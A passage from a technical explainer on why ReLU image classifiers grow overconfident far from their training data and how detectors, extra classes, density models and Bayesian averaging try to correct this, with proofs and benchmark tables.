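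The Mahalanobis score, another common detector, applies the density idea to the network's activations. It fits a normal distribution to the activations of each class, with the same spread for all classes, and measures the distance from a new input to the nearest class average. Liu and colleagues compared it with the other scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. "Passed" means the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

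| Score | CIFAR-10: passed | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: passed | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.0% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 75.5% |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 91.1% | 74.6% | 77.4% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 91.9% | 73.6% | 79.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.1% | 93.3% | 54.0% | 84.1% |

Softmax confidence comes last in every column. The Mahalanobis score was clearly the best on CIFAR-100, but a designer must tune its settings, sometimes with additional data, whereas softmax and energy need no tuning.

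No replacement for softmax confidence has proved best everywhere. *VOLTA* (2026) recounts a 2019 comparison in which ODIN did best for ImageNet, while OpenMax and the Mahalanobis score did best for photographs of places. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that in large evaluations, scores computed from an already trained network often stop improving when the unfamiliar images resemble known classes. *SABRE* (2026) describes softmax confidence as the earliest of these scores and still the most cited. Studies such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still use softmax confidence as a standard point of comparison.

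*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), one of the hardest recent tests, takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set and applies 21 detectors to eight classifiers. Every detector does badly. Even the best combination of detector and classifier accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For every classifier, a Mahalanobis-type score was the best or within 2.3 percentage points of the best.

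Some older benchmarks instead make detectors look worse than they are, because some of their supposedly unfamiliar images show a known class. When *Fi-ImageNet-1k* used cleaned versions of 11 such datasets, the average share of images that passed as familiar fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

A detector that does well on some benchmarks can do much worse on another. In the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* study, the classifier that did best on the other datasets accepted an average of 21.2% of the unfamiliar images in them, but 65.0% of those in the new benchmark. *SABRE* notes that designers who choose a detector by its benchmark results commonly assume it will work equally well in use.

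## The 2019 proof that confidence grows far from the training data

The body-weight classifier labels a 30 kg penguin a dog with almost complete confidence, and its confidence would be even higher for a 60 kg penguin. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that almost any network built from ReLU units behaves this way once its inputs are large enough. They presented the result at a computer vision conference in 2019.

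A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with max or average pooling, and with "leaky" units, which output a small fraction of the sum when it is negative. This includes the LeNet and ResNet classifiers in the paper's experiments.

### The theorem

Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. Inside region l, the logits are an affine function of the input x, meaning a linear function plus constants:

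f(x) = Vₗx + aₗ

The matrix Vₗ has one row for each of the K classes. Suppose that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x there is a class k for which

exp(fₖ(αx)) / (exp(f₁(αx)) + … + exp(f_K(αx))) → 1 as α → ∞

If every number in the input is multiplied by the same factor α, the confidence approaches 100% as α keeps increasing. "Almost every" allows for exceptions that together have zero volume, like a line in a plane.

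The proof has four steps:

1. The network is affine in each region. Every hidden unit is either on, passing along its weighted sum, or off. As long as no unit switches, each layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network reduces to one affine function. With N hidden units there are at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, and therefore finitely many regions. Linear inequalities define each region, so it is a polytope, a flat-sided shape that may extend to infinity. It is also convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it.
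2. The points αx form a ray from the origin, and this ray ends in a single region. If it left a region and came back, the stretch in between would lie outside the region while both ends lay inside, which is impossible for a convex shape. The ray can visit each region only once, so it must enter a last one and stay there.
3. In the last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of the matrix. Each logit therefore grows or falls at a constant rate, vₖ · x. Two classes have the same rate only if (vₖ − vₘ) · x = 0, and since the rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation lie on a hyperplane, which has zero volume. For every other input, one class has the highest rate.
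4. The probability of that class is 1 / (1 + S), where S adds up a term exp(−gₘα + cₘ) for every other class m. Here gₘ is the difference between the two rates, which is positive, and cₘ is a constant. Every term shrinks to zero as α grows, so the probability tends to 1.

The gap between the logits grows in proportion to α, so confidence approaches 100% exponentially fast. The argument holds whether or not the winning class is correct.

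### Two logits on a line

Suppose a network has one input x and two ReLU units, and its logits are the units' outputs, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The first logit minus the second is x, so for positive x the confidence in the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The last column shows the effect of dividing the logits by a temperature of 10.

| x | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|
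| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73% |
| 100 | over 99.999% | 99.995% |

Temperature scaling makes the network less confident at every point in the table, but the network reaches the original confidences at ten times the distance. Hein and colleagues point out that neither temperature scaling nor a reject option can detect the inputs their theorem describes.

The condition about identical rows matters. If the second logit is always 0, both logits are 0 whenever x is negative, and the confidence stays at 50% however far x falls. The matrix for the negative region has two identical rows, each a single zero. For positive x, the confidence still grows as before.

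Hein and colleagues consider it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network would violate the condition unless its output were constant. That claim is too strong for small networks. If a network has a single hidden layer with no more units than inputs, and the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, there are always directions in which all the units eventually switch off and the logits stop changing. But these directions are extremely rare. A unit with randomly oriented weights is eventually off in half of all directions, so 80 such units are all off in only about one direction in 10²⁴. The theorem's conclusion still holds in the regions where the rows differ.

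### When only one input grows

A single measurement can leave its usual range while the others stay within theirs. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extended the theorem to this case. Inputs that stay fixed add only a constant to each weighted sum in the first layer, so one can treat the network as a smaller ReLU network that receives only the growing inputs and apply the original theorem. The smaller network must also meet the condition about identical rows. A network that ignores the growing input doesn't meet it, and its confidence stays the same as that input grows.

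The 2024 thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* proves that several other measures of uncertainty, including some computed from multiple ReLU networks together, settle at fixed values as one input feature grows. Beyond some point, these measures no longer depend on how far the input is from the training data.

For Hoffmann and Klein, the growing input was time. Their classifier used a brain scan and its date to assign a person to one of three stages, from normal to Alzheimer's disease. They trained it on data from 2005 to 2008. Its expected calibration error was 0.10 on test data from the same period, 0.52 on data from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on data from 2023 to 2025. (Treating the weights of the last layer as uncertain reduced the last two figures to 0.38 and 0.34.)

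These results agree with the theorem but don't isolate its effect. The classifier also became much less accurate (its average F1 score fell from 49% to about 6%), and the participants' brains had changed over time. The most recent test set contains only 11 observations.

### Why radial units behave differently

Hein and colleagues also proved the opposite result for a radial basis function network with a unit centred on each training point. The logit of class k is

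fₖ(x) = wₖ₁ exp(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + … + wₖ_N exp(−γ‖x − x_N‖²)

where x₁ to x_N are the training points, the w's are weights and γ sets how quickly a unit's response fades. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest such total. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

then the probability of every class is within ε of 1/K. The reason is that every unit's response is at most exp(−γr²), so no two logits can differ by more than A exp(−γr²), which shrinks to zero with distance.

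With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.5. Beyond that, the confidence is at most 51%. Weights ten times as large would increase the distance only to 2.9. The formula has no constants in the final layer, so the theorem doesn't cover radial networks that have them, like the one Vasconcelos built by hand.

### Images have a limited range

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a maximum. If they run from 0 to 1, multiplying a photograph with any value above 0.5 by α takes it out of range before α reaches 2.

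They nevertheless tested the proof's construction on images of uniform random noise, multiplying each image by an increasing factor α until an ordinarily trained network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They then clipped the scaled images to the permitted range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of them still received more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the noise values exceed 1 and are clipped to full brightness, so these images are mostly white with coloured specks.

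The theorem also concerns an input's distance from the training data, not whether its class was in that data. A penguin photograph may be no further from the training data, pixel by pixel, than an ordinary photograph of a cat, even if the classifier was never trained on penguins. An extremely bright picture of a dog is far from the data, but it still shows a dog, and the classifier may be right to label it as one.

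Hein and colleagues tested less extreme inputs by measuring the average confidence of ordinarily trained networks on images from other sources. They made their noise images from random or shuffled pixels, which they blurred and then rescaled to full contrast.

| Trained on | Shown | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST test digits | 99.1% | |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 88.3% |
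| MNIST | Clothing | 65.4% | 97.2% |
| MNIST | Noise | 46.3% | 99.8% |
| SVHN | SVHN test images | 98.0% | |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 93.8% |
| SVHN | Noise | 72.0% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 test images | 75.1% | |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 57.0% | 71.0% |
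| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 61.4% | 67.2% |

These averages are too high for inputs that mostly belong to none of the classes, but they are well below 100% and below the averages for familiar images. They fit the pattern that Hendrycks and Gimpel had found. Hein and colleagues also searched near each noise image for the image that received the highest confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3. The mean confidence rose to 100% for all four networks, even though the images still looked like noise.

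Moving further from the training data doesn't always increase confidence, either. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often converge to a constant. This constant tends to be close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, that prediction would be 50% for each.

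Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that the two findings describe different conditions. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which limit the activations, and an unfamiliar input with very many features may leave the network producing little more than its built-in constants. They also mention that softmax outputs can't grow without limit, but this doesn't explain the difference, because confidence can approach 100% without the outputs exceeding 1. The two findings are compatible in any case, since one is a tendency to become less confident on unfamiliar photographs and the other is a theorem about inputs multiplied by an ever larger factor.

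### An extra class that grows faster

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change in architecture could remove the problem far from the data. Their training methods, CEDA and ACET, use noise images to lower confidence, but even ACET networks reached 99.9% confidence when the noise was scaled up enough.

Adding an ordinary "none of the above" class doesn't solve the problem, because its logit is just another affine function in the outermost regions and may not grow fastest. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, designed an extra class whose logit grows faster than any of the others. If h₁ to hₙ are the activations that enter the last layer, the extra logit is

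z = w₁h₁² + … + wₙhₙ² + b

where all the weights w are positive. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the activations, while this one grows with their squares.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the extra logit is 0.1x² − 3. Confidence in the first class is 98.9% at x = 5 and 95% at x = 10. The extra class overtakes the first class at about x = 12.4, and by x = 15 confidence in the first class has fallen to 1%.

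Rashid and colleagues proved that in any network with this extra class, no original class's probability approaches 100% as an input moves infinitely far from the training data. This guarantee is weak by itself, since it still permits a probability of 99.99%. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the extra class eventually has the highest probability for almost any input, as long as the activations keep growing. Neither guarantee specifies how far away an input must be.

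The method, PreLoad, needs unfamiliar images to train the extra class, and the study used 300,000 of them. The next table compares PreLoad with an ordinary extra class trained on unfamiliar images and with a density model fitted to the network's activations. It shows the share of unfamiliar inputs that passed a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The distant inputs were random noise multiplied by 10,000. The other unfamiliar inputs came from six sources, two of which were noise within the normal range.

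| Method | CIFAR-10: distant | CIFAR-10: other | CIFAR-100: distant | CIFAR-100: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 77.2% |
| Density model | 0% | 38.0% | 0% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 20% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 25.9% |

The 20% is an average over five training runs with an error bar of 20 points, which would be the result if one run had failed completely and the other four had not failed at all. PreLoad avoids that risk. But on the other inputs, the two kinds of extra class performed about equally well, so the improvement there probably comes from training on unfamiliar images rather than from the squared activations.

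### A classifier with a bound on its confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, kept the ReLU network but combined its softmax output with two density models. One describes the training data and the other describes a broad collection of background images. The probability of class k becomes

P(k | x) = [sₖ(x) p_in(x) + (λ/K) p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

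Here sₖ is the softmax output, p_in and p_out are the two densities, and λ is the assumed ratio of background inputs to familiar ones, which the study set to 1. Smyth's antenna monitor gave the remaining probability to an "unknown" state. Meinke and Hein instead spread it evenly over the K known classes, so an unfamiliar input gets a confidence near 1/K.

Both densities are mixtures of 100 bell-shaped curves. The guarantee requires every curve in the background density to be wider than every curve in the training data's density. Wider curves fall more slowly, so the background density dominates far from the data, and the probability of every class tends to 1/K. If the training data's curves were wider, their density would dominate there instead, and the network's own confidence would return.

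In the one-dimensional example, suppose p_in is a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and p_out has the same centre and a standard deviation of 10. The confidence at x = 1 drops from 73% to 70%. At x = 5 it drops from 99.3% to 50.002%.

Meinke and Hein derived an explicit distance beyond which no class probability exceeds (1 + ε)/K, for any chosen ε. They also derived an upper limit on the confidence throughout a ball around any given input, including at points that an attacker's search might miss. This second limit is useful for images because it doesn't require moving outside the permitted range of pixel values.

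To test it, they took 200 images of uniform noise for each of five datasets and found a ball around each image in which the limit was at most 1.1/K for K classes, or 11% for ten. They then searched the same balls for images that would make other classifiers confident. For an ordinary network, the search always found an image that the network classified with more confidence than the median familiar image. Their own classifier could not fail this test, because they had chosen the balls using its guarantee.

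The density models added little on ordinary unfamiliar images. A standard CIFAR-10 network separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 87.3%. The combined classifier reached 94.2%, but a network trained without density models to be uncertain about the same background images reached 95.3%. If a penguin photograph is much more probable under the training density than under the background density, the formula leaves the softmax confidence almost unchanged.

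The guarantee requires background images, two density models and a constraint on their widths during training. It also raised the error rate slightly, from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. Combining the densities with a trained network never changes which class the network ranks first, so the extra errors must come from training the parts together.

### Normalisation layers and transformers

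Many newer networks contain layers that the theorem doesn't cover. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, subtracts the mean of a layer's activations for the current input and divides by their standard deviation. This gives the activations a fixed overall size, however large they were before. Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits computed from them are therefore bounded, so the confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 100%. A skip connection that carried unnormalised activations around the layer to the output would remove this bound.

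The theorem still applies to networks with batch normalisation. When the network is in use, batch normalisation normally applies averages stored during training instead of computing them from the current input, so it is another affine function.

Confidence can still be high when the logits are limited. In the one-dimensional example, the two activations for positive x are x and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both x/2, so layer normalisation turns them into 1 and −1, whatever the value of x. If these are the logits, the confidence is 88% for every positive input. If the last layer multiplies them by 5, it is 99.995%. The confidence no longer grows with distance, but it doesn't fall either, because the layers after normalisation receive the same values at x = 1 and x = 1,000,000.

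Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied how training affects this limit in infinitely wide networks that predict a number and are trained until they converge. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average prediction over random starting weights grow without limit. A single normalisation layer anywhere in a fully connected network keeps this average bounded for any finite training set. The result depends on training, because no single limit applies to all the networks that fit the data equally well.

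Ziomek and colleagues also tested ordinary networks of finite width. In one experiment, networks trained on smaller proteins predicted a structural measurement for larger ones. The predictions explained 31% of the variation without layer normalisation and 50% with it, although on smaller proteins the results were about the same. The researchers stress that a bounded prediction need not be correct.

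Many transformers also replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that multiplies the weighted sum s by the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. This change alone makes little difference far from the data, because GELU is almost equal to s for large positive sums and almost zero for large negative ones. If GELU replaces ReLU in the one-dimensional example, the gap between the logits is still exactly x, so every confidence in the first table stays the same.

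Rocha and colleagues found similar behaviour in small trained networks without normalisation. They trained GELU networks to compute x² between −3 and 3, then tested them on much larger inputs. A single GELU unit grows in only one direction, but 14 of the 15 networks grew without limit in both, because they contained some units that grow as x increases and others that grow as x decreases.

Normalisation therefore matters more than the choice of activation function, but a normalised network can still make confident mistakes. The transformer ViT-B/16 has bounded logits because of a normalisation layer just before its output layer, yet Gupta and colleagues fooled it with static.

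## Averaging over many plausible networks

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to a network with one fixed set of weights. Training produces only one such set, although many others would fit the training data about as well. Networks with these other weights would also distinguish cats from dogs, but they might give different predictions for a penguin. If so, a trained network is overconfident partly because its predictions are based on only one of these sets, and averaging the predictions of many plausible networks should lower the confidence wherever those predictions differ.

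A network that averages in this way is called a Bayesian neural network. Before seeing the data, we choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction is the average of the network's outputs over all possible weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of ordinary size, so practical methods approximate it.

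### Error bars from the curvature of the loss

Denker and LeCun derived an approximation in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* (1990), while working on digit readers at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They pointed out that having too few training examples can leave the weights uncertain, even if the data is perfectly clean.

The trained weights minimize the loss. The more steeply the loss rises when one weight changes, the more tightly the data constrain that weight's plausible values. Near the minimum the loss is roughly quadratic, and the probability of a set of weights falls exponentially as the loss rises, so the plausible values roughly follow a normal distribution. Leaving the prior aside, the variance of weight i is 1/(βhᵢ), where hᵢ is the curvature of the loss for that weight and β expresses the overall confidence in the data.

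An uncertain weight matters only if the output depends on it. If γᵢ is the rate at which an output changes with weight i, the variance of the output is

s² = γ₁² / (βh₁) + γ₂² / (βh₂) + …

The square root, s, is an error bar that differs from input to input. In the body-weight classifier, suppose the log-odds of "dog" are b × (weight − 6), and the estimate of b from the data is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The log-odds are then 2 ± 0.2 for an 8 kg dog and 24 ± 2.4 for the 30 kg penguin.

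### Moderated outputs

An error bar doesn't change the confidence by itself. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier's output should already be an average over the posterior, and proposed a simple approximation. For two classes, let a be the logit at the trained weights and s² its variance. The derivation has three steps:

1. Replace the sigmoid function with Φ(λa), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The two curves have the same slope at zero if λ² = π/8, and they stay close to each other elsewhere.
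2. Average Φ(λA) over logits A that follow a normal distribution with mean a and variance s². This average is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below λA, or in other words that Z − λA is negative. Since Z − λA is normal with mean −λa and variance 1 + λ²s², the probability is Φ(λa / √(1 + λ²s²)).
3. Turn Φ back into the sigmoid, which gives

average probability ≈ sigmoid(a / √(1 + πs²/8))

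MacKay called this "moderation" of the classifier's outputs. For the penguin photograph, which has a logit gap of 5, moderation lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 98.6% if s is 1, 82% if s is 5 and 60% if s is 20.

The formula works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. With two classes, ordinary temperature scaling can't change how inputs rank by confidence, but moderation can, because it lowers confidence most where the plausible networks' outputs differ most. It never moves a probability across 50%, so the predicted classes stay the same.

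MacKay showed that moderated outputs performed better than those of the single most probable network. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) also credit his experiments with showing that uncertainty is naturally high in regions the training data don't cover, and they set out to prove something similar for ReLU networks in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*.

### A ceiling on confidence

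Far from the data, the logit a of a ReLU network grows in proportion to distance, so a single network's confidence approaches 100%. But the logit's sensitivity to each weight also grows in proportion to distance, and so does s, the standard deviation of the logit across plausible networks. Once s is large, the 1 in the moderated logit, a/√(1 + πs²/8), becomes negligible, leaving about 1.6 × a/s. Since a and s both grow in proportion to distance, this ratio levels off, and so does the confidence, at a value below 100%.

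If a = x and s² = x², for example, the confidence at x = 5 is 82% instead of 99.3%, and it never exceeds about 83%. At such distances, each plausible network assigns almost all the probability to one class, so the average confidence is roughly the share of networks that predict the more common choice. In this example, the mean of the normal distribution equals its standard deviation, so 84% of its values are positive, which the formula approximates as 83%.

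The ceiling can still be very high. In the body-weight example, a is ten times s at every weight, so the ceiling is about 99.99999%, and the moderated classifier gives the 30 kg penguin a 99.9998% probability of being a dog. Nearly all plausible values of b are positive, so nearly all plausible classifiers give heavier animals a higher probability of being dogs. Weighing more cats and dogs would make b more certain and raise the ceiling further.

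Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the ceiling exists for two-class networks under the moderation formula, even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain. In that case the confidence far away is at most

sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πv/8))

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of last-layer weights and v is their smallest variance in any direction. If the data determine one combination of weights very precisely, v is tiny and the bound is close to 100%.

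Kristiadi and colleagues obtained the variances with a Laplace approximation. Like Denker and LeCun's method, it centres a normal distribution on the trained weights and derives its spread from the curvature of the loss. It works on an already trained network. However, the method requires choosing a width for the prior, and a wide prior lowers confidence on familiar images too. They chose the width by balancing accurate probabilities on familiar images against uncertainty on images of uniform noise, so their method did use some unfamiliar inputs.

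The two-class tests used noise images multiplied by 100. For the two CIFAR-10 classes that are hardest to tell apart, a standard network's mean confidence on this noise was 98.9%, and last-layer averaging reduced it to 50.6%. The averaging also reduced mean confidence on familiar photographs from 96.3% to 76.4%.

The next table covers networks with ten or a hundred classes, which the theorem doesn't. The distant noise is uniform noise multiplied by 2,000.

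| Trained on | Shown | Mean confidence: standard | Mean confidence: averaged | AUROC: standard | AUROC: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 82.3% | 70.2% | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| MNIST | Distant noise | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 62.5% | 45.9% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distant noise | 98.7% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 53.5% | 42.7% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
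| CIFAR-100 | Distant noise | 99.5% | 5.9% | 2.8% | 99.9% |

Last-layer averaging solved the problem of distant noise for the CIFAR networks but failed on MNIST. Averaging over all the layers, with a more detailed approximation of the weights' variances, brought the MNIST network's confidence on the noise down to 55.6% and its AUROC up to 97.3%. It was also much slower, taking 151 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for last-layer averaging and 1.2 seconds for the standard network.

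On ordinary unfamiliar images, averaging lowered the confidence scores considerably but did not change their order much, so the AUROC rose by less than three percentage points. This may be because the last-layer variance grows with the square of the activations, and Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar photographs tend to produce weaker activations than familiar ones. The correction is then largest for inputs with strong activations, like the distant noise.

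### Removing the ceiling

The same three researchers then tried to lower the confidence far from the data to 1/K for K classes. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) traced the ceiling to the finite number of ReLU units and added infinitely many more. The new units' weights average zero, so the units add variance to the logits without changing their mean.

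A unit that switches on at distance c from the data outputs x − c at distance x, so it adds variance in proportion to (x − c)². Any finite number of such units gives a total that eventually grows with the square of x. If units switch on at every distance from zero onwards, adding up (x − c)² for all c between 0 and x gives x³/3. The logit still grows only in proportion to x, so the moderated logit shrinks towards zero. In the one-dimensional example, the effect looks like this:

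| x | One network | Variance x² | Variance x² + 0.1x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 83% | 75% |
| 100 | over 99.999% | 83% | 62% |
| 10,000 | over 99.999% | 83% | 51% |

The theorem holds for any number of classes, although it relies on approximations like MacKay's. The decline is slow, and the added variance is negligible near the training data, where most unfamiliar photographs lie. For practical use, Kristiadi and colleagues therefore added units to the hidden layers as well, so that an image with unusual activations also gets a larger variance.

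They compared this method with several others, including an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from separately trained networks. For each network, the table shows the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
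| Ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer averaging | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| Added units | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| Added units, tuned with noise images | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The added units nearly solved the MNIST tests but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 without noise images for tuning. Tuning with noise helped on every dataset but slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. On CIFAR-100, even the best method accepted 63% of the unfamiliar images.

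### Ensembles and dropout

Ensembles are the simplest way to average over networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training about five networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The paper presents this as a non-Bayesian alternative, since it needs no prior or posterior.

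Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell compared ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks, with Gal and Ghahramani's Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout randomly switches off units during training. The Monte Carlo version also does this when the network is in use, running each input through it several times and averaging the results. In one test, networks trained on MNIST digits were given letters in printed typefaces. The entropy of the predictions for letters rose much faster as networks were added to the ensemble than as dropout samples were added. Dropout still gave some letters an entropy near zero, meaning it was almost certain that each was a particular digit. Networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs gave similar results.

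The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1. They can also agree on inputs far from the data, where each ReLU network assigns nearly 100% confidence to some class. If three out of five networks predict "dog" and two predict "cat", the average confidence in "dog" is about 60%. If all five predict "dog", the average is nearly 100%, so averaging doesn't guarantee any lower limit on how confident the ensemble can be. Because the networks learn from the same examples, they are not independent and may agree more often than five independent coin tosses, which all match only one time in 16.

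In the larger comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles usually did best, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Doubling the filters in a single network did not have the same effect on distorted photographs. On such photographs, dropout throughout the network generally beat temperature scaling. Applying dropout or another Bayesian approximation only to the last layer did worse than a standard network, both on house numbers and on text from an unrelated source.

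Ovadia and colleagues' results seem to contradict the good results Kristiadi and colleagues got with last-layer Laplace approximations. The two studies used different methods, but they also tuned them differently. Ovadia and colleagues used held-out data like the training data, and tuning on such data doesn't favor settings that make a network uncertain about other kinds of input. Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images. Some of the success credited to being "a bit Bayesian" may therefore come from tuning on noise.

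Crude approximations could also explain why averaging helps so little on unfamiliar photographs. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) tests this explanation with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that draws many sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability. On CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from two other sources.

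| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.7% | 88.1% |
| Ensemble | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| ODIN | 85.8% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis score | 88.2% | 99.1% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo averages over the posterior much more faithfully than an ensemble does, but it was only slightly better, and on house numbers the two specialised detectors were far ahead of both. On distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, it did worse than every other training method in the comparison, and even a single ordinary network was more accurate when the distortions were strong. Better approximations of the posterior are therefore unlikely to close the gap.

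### When the plausible networks agree

Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that plausible networks will disagree about unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, illustrate this with two candidate functions that give different outputs for every input. Once the data rule out one function, no uncertainty remains about the output for any input, however unfamiliar.

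Networks can also agree on an unseen class because it has the same features as a known one. Last-layer averaging computes both the logit and its variance from the final activations. If a wolf produces the same activations as a dog, it gets the same logit, variance and confidence.

D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks to find out whether the problem arises with real network designs and an exact posterior. For these networks, the exact posterior can be computed when the task is to predict a number. Such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which a formula called a kernel specifies how closely the outputs for two inputs are related. If the kernel depends only on the distance between the inputs, uncertainty starts out equally high everywhere and falls only near the training data. It then behaves roughly like a constant minus the density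 of the data, as required for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The kernel of a ReLU network doesn't have this property, and its uncertainty did not follow the data. Finite networks gave similar results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, as *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) had also reported. In a test on MNIST, an infinitely wide ReLU network was much more uncertain about the most uncertain digit than about the least uncertain picture of clothing. This shows that the two ranges overlap, but not that the network is usually less uncertain about clothing.

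One response is to choose a network whose plausible versions do disagree away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning found that networks with cosine or radial units have kernels close to the distance-based one, and that these networks gave the desired uncertainty in problems with few input variables. With many input variables, the comparison to a density estimate probably breaks down. The infinite extension of ReLU networks is similar, since its uncertainty far from the data comes from units the designers added, not from the training data.

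Such a choice can make the predictions worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data with a repeating pattern in two ways. With a prior that allowed only repeating functions, the mean squared error on new data was 0.014, compared with 0.029 with the distance-based kernel. But the predictions were also confident far outside the training data, because the prior implied that the pattern would continue. Prior knowledge that improves predictions can therefore remove the uncertainty that would have helped identify an unfamiliar input.

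Averaging can help most when training data are scarce, because many different sets of weights remain plausible. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and compared five Bayesian scores with four standard ones for detecting unfamiliar images. The Bayesian scores performed better than their standard counterparts.

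These results are weak evidence about models trained on millions of images. Last-layer averaging is still practical for these models because the computation it adds doesn't depend on the number of layers below. But more data usually narrows the range of plausible last-layer weights, which raises the maximum confidence, just as weighing more cats and dogs would in the body-weight classifier.

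## Training on examples of what to reject

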